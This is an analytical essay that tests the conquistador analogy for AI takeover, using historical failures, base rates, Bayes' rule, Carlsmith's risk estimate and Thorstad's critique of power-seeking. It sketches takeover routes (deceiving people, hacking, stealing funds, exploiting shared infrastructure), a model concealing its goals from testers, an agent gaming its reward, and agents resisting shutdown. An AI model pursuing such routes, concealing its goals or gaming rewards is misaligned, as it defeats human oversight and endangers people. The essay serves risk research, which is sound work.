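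The size of the Spanish lead matters because Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that an AI would need only a moderate lead. If the Spanish lead was huge, the conquests show only that a huge lead is enough, which few people doubted. Townsend goes further and calls the outcome inevitable, for Cortés "or some other soon-to-follow expedition", but no one can know that about a war that happened once.

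Evidence from Peru suggests that a military lead can shrink. R. Alan Covey, one of the historians in Dyck's review, gives examples of Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Restall objects to the weapons argument for a different reason. SuperSummary quotes him calling the claim that weaponry explains everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth", the belief that Europeans won because they were better.

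### Intelligence and accumulated knowledge

Townsend puts technology at the centre of her account but rejects the superiority myth, arguing that people can be better equipped without being cleverer or more deserving. Her explanation of the technological gap comes from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which traces it back to plants. People take up farming sooner where protein-rich wild plants grow, and farming supports larger populations, which over time produce more inventions. The Fertile Crescent had wheat and peas, which spread easily along Eurasia's east-west axis because conditions there stay fairly similar. In Mexico the wild ancestor of maize had tiny bunches of seeds, and people needed thousands of years of part-time cultivation to turn it into a crop worth settling down for. The Spaniards who arrived in 1519 therefore had the benefits of a long head start. Specialists have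 since criticized Diamond, and Covey plays down both technology and disease, but these criticisms don't support the view that the Spaniards won because they were more intelligent.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues more generally in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance less to individual cleverness than to cultural accumulation. People learn from one another, so each generation inherits more know-how than anyone could work out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861. The explorers ran out of food in country where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, as Aboriginal people did, but without the preparation that makes it safe, and Burke and Wills died. The one member of their party who got home survived because he lived with the local Yandruwandha people. If Henrich is right, Russell's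 comparison with chimpanzees is also less straightforward than it seems, because a human without inherited knowledge would not be very formidable in a forest.

Kokotajlo tries to separate equipment from everything else by imagining 500 local warriors whom Cortés arms and trains, then leaves to themselves. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico and credits the difference to the Spaniards' experience. But Cortés's equipment was only the portable part of Spanish technology. Townsend's list also includes ships, navigation tools and printing presses, and she thinks that the allies understood the importance of the Spaniards' links to distant lands. The 500 warriors would have had no way to replace powder, swords or horses, and might have failed for that reason alone, however experienced they were.

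It is also far from obvious that 500 Tlaxcalans with horses, steel and cannon would have failed against the Aztecs. Tlaxcala was an old enemy of the Aztecs, so they would not have needed to win it over, and they could have approached the same discontented cities that joined Cortés. The Incas' use of captured horses is only a distant parallel. The Incas failed to retake Cuzco, but they were fighting Spaniards who had the same equipment and Andean allies of their own, so their failure does not settle the question.

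Historians support one step in Kokotajlo's reasoning. He argued that the conquerors could not all have been exceptional men, so they must have shared some advantage. Rinke likewise calls Cortés a "typical representative" of the minor Spanish nobles who went overseas to make their fortune. But if ordinary men could win these victories, they had inherited their shared advantage from their society, which further weakens the case for superior intelligence.

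The evidence that the Spanish advantage was cunning is mixed, even in Kokotajlo's notes. Before reading Prescott, he was 65 per cent confident that he would find the Aztecs at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning. Afterwards he marked the answer as unclear, and he was surprised by how well they had tracked Cortés from his first arrival. Townsend adds that many stories of Aztec paralysis come from Indigenous students of the Franciscans in the 1550s, sons and grandsons of the old elite who had reason to want an explanation for its failure. She also writes that the Aztecs noticed the split between Cortés and Narváez, planned to use it, and drove the Spaniards out of the city, which bears on Kokotajlo's question of why no local ruler exploited the Europeans' quarrels.

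Peru fits his explanation better. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, while Kokotajlo found that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Atahualpa's retinue walked unarmed into an ambush much like one that had already worked. In a television documentary, Diamond pointed to a published account of Cortés's methods that is still in the library of the University of Salamanca. Kokotajlo thinks that writing mattered less than the Spaniards' long experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples.

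### Whether an AI could do without the experience

The conquests don't provide a test of Kokotajlo's assumption that greater intelligence could give an AI what experience gave the conquistadors, because the two sides did not differ in intelligence as far as anyone can tell. The case of Burke and Wills is evidence that human cleverness is a poor substitute for local knowledge, but they were no cleverer than the people who knew how to cook nardoo. A superintelligence might be able to work out such knowledge by reasoning, or it might need to make many mistakes first, as people do.

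The stronger reply is that an AI can have both intelligence and accumulated knowledge. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing starts with much of what people have recorded, including published accounts of Cortés, whereas Pizarro had to ask Cortés for an interview. If the Spaniards won through inherited know-how, an AI that has inherited more of it than any single person looks more like them, and the objection from culture begins to support Kokotajlo's argument.

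The historical record has faults, though. Cortés's letters claim that he held Moctezuma captive and quietly controlled the kingdom for months. If Townsend is right, he seized Moctezuma late and in desperation, and a revolt followed within weeks. An AI that took its idea of a takeover from those letters would then be learning from a lie that Cortés told for legal reasons. People can also study the same history, including how the Spaniards recruited allies, whereas the Incas did not know what Pizarro had learned from Cortés. A similar imbalance could still arise if an AI understood people much better than they understood it.

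An AI might also produce the technology. Henrich argues that large groups that share what they learn invent more than small ones. Many copies of an AI system that shared their discoveries would resemble such a group, and they might accumulate in years what took Eurasia millennia. Whether they could depends on how much of invention is thinking and how much is trying things out in the physical world. The farmers who bred maize had to wait for each harvest, and an AI that designed a new crop or alloy would still have to grow or cast it. It would need laboratories and factories and, at first, people to run them.

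## Failed expeditions and the charge of cherry-picking

Kokotajlo's list of possible explanations for the conquests begins with "I cherry-picked my case studies", which he labels the wrong answer. He grants that history has plenty of great conquerors, such as Alexander and Genghis Khan, and that some of them may simply have been very talented or very lucky. But Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque came from the same small region at about the same time and took on three different empires, and dozens of others who followed were less successful but still did very well. He thinks this cannot be a coincidence. He adds that the conquistadors did not have many failures and only a few successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean where they could have failed.

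He found Albuquerque by predicting, from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro, that similar things had happened elsewhere at around that time. The successful prediction is some evidence for the pattern, but he was looking for another success, and such a search will not turn up failures. To find those, he would have needed a list of all the expeditions that set out.

The argument from coincidence has a similar gap. If one shop sells nine-tenths of a town's lottery tickets, most of the winners will have bought their tickets there, even if its tickets are no more likely to win. In the early sixteenth century, Spaniards and Portuguese were almost the only people sending small armed parties across oceans. Even if such parties usually failed, the few that succeeded would have come from Spain and Portugal. The cluster shows that the conquerors had something in common, but they might have shared little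 more than ocean-going ships and a willingness to use them. In a comment on his post, Kokotajlo said he vaguely worried that the conquistadors had all just been lucky, though he did not find this plausible.

### Aden and the Red Sea

Albuquerque's record is the weakest of the three. Kokotajlo says he completed his plan to control the Indian Ocean's trade by 1513. In the spring of that year, Albuquerque attacked Aden, the walled port near the mouth of the Red Sea, with about 1,000 Portuguese and 400 soldiers from the Malabar coast of India, but the defenders drove him off. Spices passed through the Red Sea on their way to Egypt and the Mediterranean, so the plan could not work while that route stayed open.

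The immediate cause of the failure at Aden was broken ladders. *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* includes a translated account by a Portuguese participant, who says he had advised on the weakest point of the wall. The defenders fled from the first stretch the attackers climbed, but elsewhere rotten ladders collapsed under the men's weight, and the attackers withdrew in disorder. The participant concluded that nobody could take Aden without plenty of battering rams, ladders, shields and picks, all of which had failed the Portuguese. Albuquerque gave much the same explanation to the city's commander. Both men had a motive to blame the equipment, because the alternative was to credit the defenders.

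The Portuguese never closed the Red Sea. Military Wiki's *Attack on Jeddah*, a weak source because hobbyists wrote it, lists two failed attacks on Jeddah, the port that serves Mecca, in 1517 and 1541, the second with 85 ships. Albuquerque forced Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, to submit in 1507, but he lost it within months and did not secure it until 1515. So the plan was unfinished in 1513, and its most ambitious part, shutting out everyone else, never succeeded.

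Afonso de Albuquerque did take Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, which was remarkable for so small a force. One reader of Kokotajlo's post understated Portuguese power in calling them a very minor power among many in the region, since for decades their fleets made merchants buy passes to sail.

Chinese fleets also beat the Portuguese off the coast near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522. When the Portuguese settled at Macau in the 1550s, they had the permission of Chinese officials, to whom they later paid an annual rent.

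### Four failures in the Americas

In 1526 Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a Spanish judge from the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, took about 600 people, including women, children and enslaved Africans, to the coast of what is now Georgia or South Carolina. Ayllón died within months, and hunger, disease, a mutiny and a revolt by the enslaved Africans ended the colony. About 150 people returned. Ayllón had come mainly to settle, so his failure tests Kokotajlo's claim less directly than the other failures do.

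Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the Mexican coast in 1520, sailed from Spain in 1527 with about 600 people and a royal licence to conquer Florida. He landed there in 1528 with about 400. He sent his ships along the coast, marched inland with some 300 men in search of gold, and never saw the ships again. Hunger, illness and Apalachee archers weakened the party. The survivors built crude boats, most of which were lost along the Gulf coast, and Narváez disappeared at sea. Four men from the march reached Spanish Mexico on foot eight years after the landing, and one of them, Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, wrote a book about it. If all four had died, later readers would know little more than that Narváez went to Florida and did not come back. Failed expeditions can drop out of the historical record in this way, while successful ones stay in it.

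Hernando de Soto's expedition failed despite his experience and the size of his force. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at the capture of Atahualpa and had come home rich. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, a stronger force than Cortés had started with. He used the method he had seen work in Peru, seizing the local ruler and demanding food and porters. But each chief governed only a small territory, so a hostage was useful only until de Soto reached the next chief's territory. In 1540 a chief he was holding, Tascalusa, led him into an ambush at Mabila, in present-day Alabama. The Spaniards won the battle and killed a great many people, but they lost much of their equipment. De Soto died beside the Mississippi in 1542. About 300 of his men reached Mexico the following year, without having found gold or established a colony.

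The Mapuche of southern Chile held out longest. Pedro de Valdivia, another veteran of Peru, founded Santiago in 1541 with about 150 Spaniards and later pushed south across the Biobío River into Mapuche country. The Mapuche had no emperor to capture, and local leaders chose commanders in wartime. One of these commanders, Lautaro, had learned how the Spaniards used horses while he was Valdivia's captive. His forces killed Valdivia in 1553. The Mapuche soon had their own cavalry, and in a rising that began in 1598 they destroyed the Spanish towns on the mainland south of the river. Most of their territory stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the second half of the nineteenth century.

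Other expeditions also failed. Juan Ponce de León died in 1521 of a wound received while trying to settle Florida, and Francisco Vázquez de Coronado explored north of Mexico for two years and returned in 1542 without finding what he was looking for.

### What the failures change

Kokotajlo is wrong to say that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts. Between 1526 and 1543 the Spanish lost most of three expeditions in what is now the south-eastern United States alone. Any estimate of the likelihood of a takeover that is based on the conquests has to count these failures too.

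His main claim, that such conquests are "occasionally possible", still holds, since the two largest empires in the Americas did fall. He could also reply that the failures took place in poorer regions, and that nobody in the Americas attacked an empire and lost. This is a fair reply, up to a point. If the question is whether a small force can take control of a very large society, it would be odd to give Narváez's march the same weight as the fall of Tenochtitlan. But if only attacks on empires count, there are two cases. Both involved an epidemic and a bitter internal conflict, and in one the invaders had to flee the capital before they won.

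The failures also suggest that an empire could be easier to take over than a region with no central government. An empire had a ruler to kidnap, subject cities with grievances, storehouses that could feed an army, and officials who could keep collecting tribute for the conquerors. Narváez and de Soto found little of this. The reader who called the Portuguese a minor power similarly argued that the Maya were harder to conquer because they were already fragmented. The Spanish began their invasion of Yucatán in 1527, and the last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, held out until 1697.

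De Soto's failure is a problem for Kokotajlo's explanation of the victories, which gives a large role to experience. De Soto had gained that experience from Pizarro, but it was not enough in a place where he could not gain control of a country by taking one hostage. The Mapuche used Spanish horses and methods against the invaders more successfully than the Incas did, though they were defending, so their success does not settle what Kokotajlo's 500 armed warriors would have achieved.

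Anyone applying these cases to AI has to ask whether the modern world is more like Peru or Mapuche country. Like Mapuche country, it has no single ruler, and an AI that controlled one government would still face nearly two hundred others. But most people now depend on shared systems for electricity, payments and communication, and an AI might use these as the Spanish used the Inca roads and storehouses.

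### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

In 2020, Barnett asked Kokotajlo for a broad survey of military campaigns. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he extended the complaint about selection to AI analogies more broadly. The ten comparisons he collected include aliens, octopuses, an engineered virus, the sorcerer's apprentice and the Terminator. None is a conquest, but his objection applies to conquests too. He thinks people choose such comparisons for the picture they evoke, and that audiences come away with a detailed idea of how AI will behave that nobody has defended.

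Barnett's main example comes from a podcast in which the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, for useful ways to think about AI. She compared it to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but may tear its owner's face off when it grows up, however well it has been treated. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. People raise both from infancy, but only the chimpanzee supports the worry. He says the chimpanzee is fine for showing that a well-treated AI could turn out dangerous. But if Cotra wanted to show that this is plausible, the chimpanzee being frightening is no reason to choose it over the retriever.

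Barnett makes the same complaint about evolution. Some writers argue that an AI could end up with goals its training was not meant to produce, because evolution selected humans for having descendants and humans often want other things. Barnett asks why they don't compare training with what one person learns in a lifetime. He cites the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who points out that nobody trained modern humans in the ancestral environment and then released them into cities. Each person learns afresh in the world they grow up in, so the difference between ancient and modern behaviour is not an example of one trained system meeting unfamiliar conditions.

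Barnett accepts analogies as illustrations, but he considers them weak arguments until the writer has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that don't support the writer's point, and worked out the base rate. Kokotajlo did not do this for Spain and Portugal.

A reader who applied this method to the animals argued that a golden retriever is a more selective choice than a chimpanzee or a lion, because people have domesticated only a tiny share of the species on Earth, and each took a long time. Barnett replied that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select for it when they train an AI. He concluded that there are reasons on both sides and no strong argument for either animal. The share of tame species matters only if an AI is like an animal taken from the wild, and Barnett thinks it is more like one whose ancestors people bred.

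People who are less worried about AI have favourite comparisons too. In the same podcast, Wiblin suggested that they must be thinking of a can opener, a toaster or, more fairly, something like Google Maps, a tool that people designed for a purpose and that has never spun out of control. Cotra answered that a person decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, and that developers don't make current AI systems this way. Barnett agrees that Google Maps is a bad analogy but objects that it is also a caricature, since the more thoughtful optimists, among whom he counts Pope, Nora Belrose and Robin Hanson, don't argue like that. Chris Leong, a commenter, replied that plenty of people do think of AI as a tool.

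In that exchange, worried people offered the tool comparison as a guess about what others believe. But critics have also made reassuring comparisons. One commenter recalled that Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who doubts the danger, had compared AI to ballpoint pens. Another complained that Belrose and Pope rely on a similarity between training an AI and raising a human without examining it closely. Someone who answered the example of Cortés with Macau, where newcomers with good ships became tenants, would also be choosing a case for its ending.

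*analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to collect the analogies with points for and against each. The forum's automatic summary recommends examining new analogies carefully, "especially if expressing AI safety skepticism". If the summary is accurate, the post recommends scrutinizing skeptical analogies more than others, which is the habit Barnett complained about.

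### Whether anyone can do without analogies

Leong, replying in the discussion below Barnett's post, was not persuaded that accepting some analogies and rejecting others was improper. Everyone accepts the ones that seem relevant, he argued, so a person who likes the chimpanzee analogy and dislikes the toaster analogy may just think the chimpanzee is a better match. He defended Cotra's choice of the chimpanzee on those grounds. Many people assume that an AI will turn out well if its makers treat it as good parents treat a child, and the chimpanzee reminds them that upbringing may not be enough. Barnett asked what evidence there was that good training would fail in the case of AI. Leong's argument explains why rejecting some analogies is not hypocritical, but it doesn't answer Barnett's question, and anyone who prefers the chimpanzee still has to explain why it is the better match.

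David Manheim, another commenter, criticized the alternative Barnett had offered, a set of expectations about AI that Barnett described as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim objected that this was an appeal to intuition without visible reasoning, and called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". He noted that even the word "straightforward" depends on a picture in which going straight ahead is simpler and safer than a curve or a jump. Someone who openly uses an analogy at least lets the audience see what the argument is. Another reader thought Barnett's description of future AIs quietly invited people to think of them as children. Barnett replied that he had meant the passage as evocative language, not as an argument, and added a note to the post to clarify this.

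Manheim is right that Barnett also relied on comparison, since a forecast from current trends assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few in relevant ways. That doesn't make the two kinds of reasoning equally good. A trend can be used to make a dated prediction that can turn out to be wrong. The story of Cortés implies nothing in particular about next year's AI systems, so it can go on seeming apt whatever they do. Manheim's other complaint, that Barnett had given no concrete predictions, is therefore more damaging, because until Barnett gave some, his extrapolation was as hard to refute as the analogies he disliked.

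### Why a reference class for AI is hard to agree on

Barnett's method requires people to decide which cases are relevant before they count them. This is difficult even for the Spanish expeditions, where careful historians could agree on every event and still reach different totals. Ayllón wanted a colony more than a conquest, so his expedition might or might not belong on the list. Valdivia succeeded around Santiago but failed south of the Biobío. Cortés had lost Tenochtitlan by July 1520 and held it by August 1521, so he could count as one success, or as a failure followed by a success.

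People disagree about which reference class AI belongs to. They might group its arrival with invasions by small forces, inventions such as electricity, the domestication of animals, or the founding of companies, which also act in the world and sometimes escape their founders' control. The choice matters because invasions include many cases of takeover and the history of electrical appliances includes none. Choosing between these classes requires knowing which features of AI will determine how it behaves and how much power it gains, and people who already agreed on that would have little need for a reference class.

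In another discussion of his post, Barnett found it strange that people prefer to compare future AI with aliens, which nobody has ever met, rather than with today's AI systems. One reader replied that the alien comparison is safer because it comes with so little detail, whereas reasoning from existing systems tempts people to assume that future ones will be like them. Barnett thought that aliens come with a good deal of detail, including no shared history with humans and a ruthless pursuit of some goal. People who imagine aliens this way are imagining a newcomer much like Cortés.

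One commenter suggested that a reference class is good to the extent that nobody disputes it, and that people who keep proposing rival classes are just exchanging analogies. By that standard, AI has no good reference class yet. Some people respond that a superintelligence would be unlike anything in history, so the record of past technologies cannot reassure us about it. They may be right, but then they cannot also cite the fall of the Aztecs as evidence of what it would do. A critic who dismisses the conquests as too remote and then relies on the safety record of earlier machines is inconsistent in the same way. Both could try several reference classes and report how much the answer changes.

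## What a past conquest can show about probability

Kokotajlo wrote his post to answer a particular claim, which he identified only later, in a comment. He said he had heard it from several people, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who had given him feedback on a draft, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In his summary, one entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. It must therefore start out very powerful, as China or the United States would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI might grow that fast if progress suddenly accelerated in one place, but people who made the claim expected progress to speed up in many places at once. This is Kokotajlo's wording, which Grace and Christiano might not accept.

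He later described a cruder version, which he calls "The China Argument". In this version, China is far more capable than any one person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would need to be enormously more capable than any person to do it. He thinks people who make this argument misunderstand how conquest works, and his favourite counterexample is the conquistadors.

### How far one counterexample goes

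The fall of Tenochtitlan shows that a small force can end up ruling a society far larger than itself, but a single case does not show how likely that is.

But Kokotajlo set out to answer a claim about the whole world, which nobody has ever conquered. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, a commenter asked why there had never been a world empire if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that nobody has all the money either, although having money makes it easier to get more, and that large empires have trouble with distance, language and cohesion. Another commenter estimated that large empires before the industrial era stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split within a generation. If slow messengers and foreign languages caused these limits, an AI might escape them, but it would be less likely to do so if the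 cause was rivals joining forces against whoever was ahead.

The claim also depends on what counts as power. By 1521 Cortés had an army of allies that roughly matched the defenders, so he was not weak when he won. His power had grown quickly, which is one of the two routes the claim allows. Kokotajlo partly concedes this in his talk, saying that if the conquistadors did have more strength than the regions they conquered, it was not because of some "god-like advantage". The conquests are a better objection to the claim's account of growth than to the claim itself, because they show that a newcomer can grow by recruiting allies, without a burst of technical progress that nobody else shares.

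One commenter added that an empire may spread like a disease if each victory helps to win the next. Once the invader's advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. The commenter compared this with billionaires, who are not a million times cleverer or harder-working than other people. Kokotajlo agreed and gave up trying to measure the Spaniards' advantage by the odds they overcame.

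A counterexample can still change a probability a great deal if the estimate relied heavily on the rule it refutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you are 90 per cent sure of a rule that implies an AI takeover is impossible, and that without the rule you would put the chance at 30 per cent. Your overall estimate is 3 per cent. If a past conquest convinces you that the rule is false, your estimate rises to 30 per cent. The 30 per cent itself needs other evidence, because the conquest only refuted the rule.

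Matthew Barnett made a similar distinction in the 2020 exchange. He completely agreed that small groups with relatively little advantage can take over large areas, but denied that a small advantage is "often" sufficient by itself. The word "often" turns a claim about possibility into a claim about frequency, and Kokotajlo sometimes makes the same change. In his post, he writes that such conquests are "occasionally possible", but in a reply to a reader he says that a tiny group can have "a good shot" at quickly taking over a large region without a godlike technological advantage. One successful expedition is enough to support the claim in the post, but supporting the claim in the reply also requires knowing how many expeditions failed.

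### How the number of attempts changes the evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, describes how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. In its odds form, it compares two hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and does not change their relative odds, however dramatic it is.

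Suppose, for illustration, that small forces succeed in 10 per cent of their attempts to take over much larger societies under one hypothesis, and in 1 per cent under another. The evidence is that history contains at least three spectacular successes.

If there were only three attempts and all succeeded, that outcome had a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the higher success rate (10% per attempt) and 1 in a million at the lower one (1%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A reader who began with even odds should now favour the higher rate by 1,000 to 1, and one who began at 100 to 1 against it should now favour it by 10 to 1.

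If there were 1,000 campaigns, knowing that at least three succeeded barely helps to distinguish a 1 per cent success rate from a 10 per cent rate. At 1 per cent, about ten campaigns would succeed on average, and the chance of at least three successes is about 99.7 per cent. At 10 per cent, it is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is about 1.003, so a reader who began with even odds between the two rates still has almost even odds.

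| Attempts | Chance of at least three successes at a 1% rate | Chance of at least three successes at a 10% rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 32% | about 320 |
| 100 | 7.9% | 99.8% | about 13 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | almost 100% | about 1.003 |

So the strength of the evidence from these precedents depends on the number of attempts. When a listener asked Kokotajlo whether any would-be conquistadors had failed, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved "or something". He said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. If there were twelve failures in all, three successes in 15 attempts would still favour the 10 per cent rate over the 1 per cent rate by about 320 to 1. Each further failure would reduce the ratio by about a tenth, and the evidence would begin to favour the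 lower rate only at the 73rd failure.

A handful of failed expeditions does not settle the matter against Kokotajlo, but a longer list would. Twelve may be a fair guess for the number of Spanish parties in the Americas, though it leaves out the mutineers, pretenders, pirates and adventurers who attacked much larger societies in the rest of history. Nobody knows how many there were, partly because failures leave fewer records.

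The calculation also treats the attempts as independent and gives them all the same chance of success. Pizarro used Cortés's methods, and all three commanders had ships and weapons from the same part of Europe. Successes that share a cause are weaker evidence than independent ones, so the ratio of 1,000 is too high even for three successes in three attempts. If the success rate also varied with circumstances such as epidemics and civil wars, an average would not describe any particular campaign.

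The success rate of past conquests depends on what counts as an attempt. In the discussion of his talk, Kokotajlo recalled reading that invaders had conquered India in 19 of 21 attempts, "or something like that". If that figure is right, conquest there almost always worked, but many of those invaders had large armies, and a count can easily omit invasions that turned back at the border.

### What a rate for conquistadors leaves out

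If a historian found that small forces succeeded in 5 per cent of their attempted conquests, that would be a base rate for human conquerors. It would apply to AI only if AI belonged in the same reference class, and someone would have to argue for that separately.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the coup of September 1973, in which the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The paper uses the coup to illustrate how an established system could lose control quickly and in a way that is hard to reverse. It acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but finds it conceivable that an autonomous AI could organize something similar by coordinating remotely. Coups are easier to count than conquests by small bands, because there have been many in recent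 times and failed ones usually make the news. But a success rate for coups would describe officers who already commanded troops. An AI without troops would first have to persuade someone to act for it, and the rate would not measure how hard that is.

A success rate also doesn't measure how often anyone tries. The historian's list includes only people who decided to attack. The chance that an AI system attempts a takeover and succeeds is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A base rate from the conquests could at best supply the second number. If the chance of trying were 10 per cent and the chance of success after trying were 5 per cent, the chance of a successful takeover would be 0.5 per cent.

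A low rate of success is not very reassuring if there are many attempts. If each of a hundred independent attempts has a 1 per cent chance of success, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. AI systems might make many attempts, since people can run many copies of one program. These attempts would probably not be independent, though, because people could improve their defences after each failure, and copies of a system might repeat the same mistake.

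### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

One can estimate the risk from AI without relying on any historical conquest. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, divided one version of the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

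| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
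| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the six claims. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, particularly the first, which depended on his view in 2021 of how fast AI would progress. Anyone who regards the first claim as certain can replace 65 per cent with 100, which raises the product to about 8 per cent. The method lets people who disagree find out which number they disagree about.

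The conquests bear mainly on the fifth claim. Kokotajlo singled it out in his review of his own post, complaining that Carlsmith gave "a mere 40% credence" to a takeover even after AI systems had escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. With Carlsmith's other original figures, raising this number to 80 per cent would bring the total probability to about 10 per cent, and treating the fifth claim as certain would bring it to about 13 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether people will build and use AI systems that seek power at all, and Cortés's career provides no evidence about that.

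Carlsmith reached the 40 per cent by considering what an AI would need and what might stop it. It could try to hack into computers, steal money, hire or deceive people, or take over automated factories. Some of these routes require laboratories, factories and time, and people and other AI systems would be working against it. A trillion dollars of damage, which he describes as about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of all human power. He expects serious failures would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, but he points out that governments did not solve climate change after scientists warned them about it.

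Carlsmith does not assume that one AI would rule the world. Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave humans without power, just as chimpanzees have little control over their future although no single human rules the earth. The claim attributed to Grace and Christiano is about what a single entity needs, so it could be true without refuting Carlsmith.

Carlsmith warns against taking the multiplication too seriously. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier claims have come true, and so give the later ones probabilities that are too low. Long chains also tend to produce small totals, because few people assign a number close to 100 per cent to each step. And the catastrophe could happen in a way that makes one of the claims false. With low and high values for the claims, his total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. A version with three claims also gave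 about 5 per cent, but he had deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions, so the agreement is only a weak check.

Carlsmith's figures have serious weaknesses. They are one person's judgements, and he mentions that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. His chain of estimates is still more useful than a famous conquest for estimating probability, because it includes whether AI systems would seek power.

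### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

Carlsmith's third and fourth claims rest largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading defences of this idea do not show that a wide range of AI systems would probably seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The prediction of catastrophe depends on this much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He points out that power can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it, and that an agent can pursue some power without wanting to control humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about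 other people, fairness and the law.

Misalignment comes in degrees, so showing that AI systems will be misaligned does not show that they will be dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an AI agent rewarded when it could see few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But he thinks examples like this often involve very simple systems and come nowhere near the degree of misalignment that would make a system dangerous.

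He also tried one of Russell's scenarios on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence against the Midas story, in which the machine doesn't grasp what people really want, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do. Carlsmith had already argued that a capable system with bad goals would know which answers its testers were hoping for, so good answers may reveal little about its goals.

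Thorstad then examines attempts to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power, focusing on a 2021 result that he calls the Orbital Markov Model. In a simple example, an agent can either shut itself down permanently or enter a room where it can move among several positions. Each position, including shutdown, carries a reward. Across all possible rearrangements of these rewards, at least as many favour entering the room as favour shutdown, because the room has more positions where the highest reward could be. The theorem generalizes this example, and its supporters infer that most agents would resist being switched off.

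Thorstad objects that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. It helps to show that people could not easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not that an AI would try. He also argues that the result changes if the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland. He concludes that either the danger has an easy remedy or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

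His last objection is that counting possible rewards does not show which ones training will produce. He values helping an old lady across the road and strongly disvalues robbing her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most ways of reassigning his values among them would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. A list of possible goals does not give their probabilities unless we know how often training produces each one, just as a list of successful conquests does not show how likely conquest was unless we know how often expeditions failed.

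Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) had already raised five challenges to theorems of this kind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that his arguments, and related ones by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, are mainly negative. Both argue that support is lacking for the idea that AI systems will seek power, or at least for a version strong enough to make catastrophe likely, and neither claims to give a comprehensive case against it. The same is true of Thorstad's 2026 paper. If it succeeds, readers should discard whatever confidence they drew from those defences, but the paper does not show that the probability is close to zero.

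### How much weight an analogy deserves

A commenter on Barnett's 2024 post about analogies suggested, as a rule of thumb, that people may make analogies freely but others should treat them as weak evidence, below models and reference classes. The commenter also thought it fair to answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, provided that the exchange is short and people then look at how the compared things are alike and different. The commenter thought this was often a good first step towards a real model.

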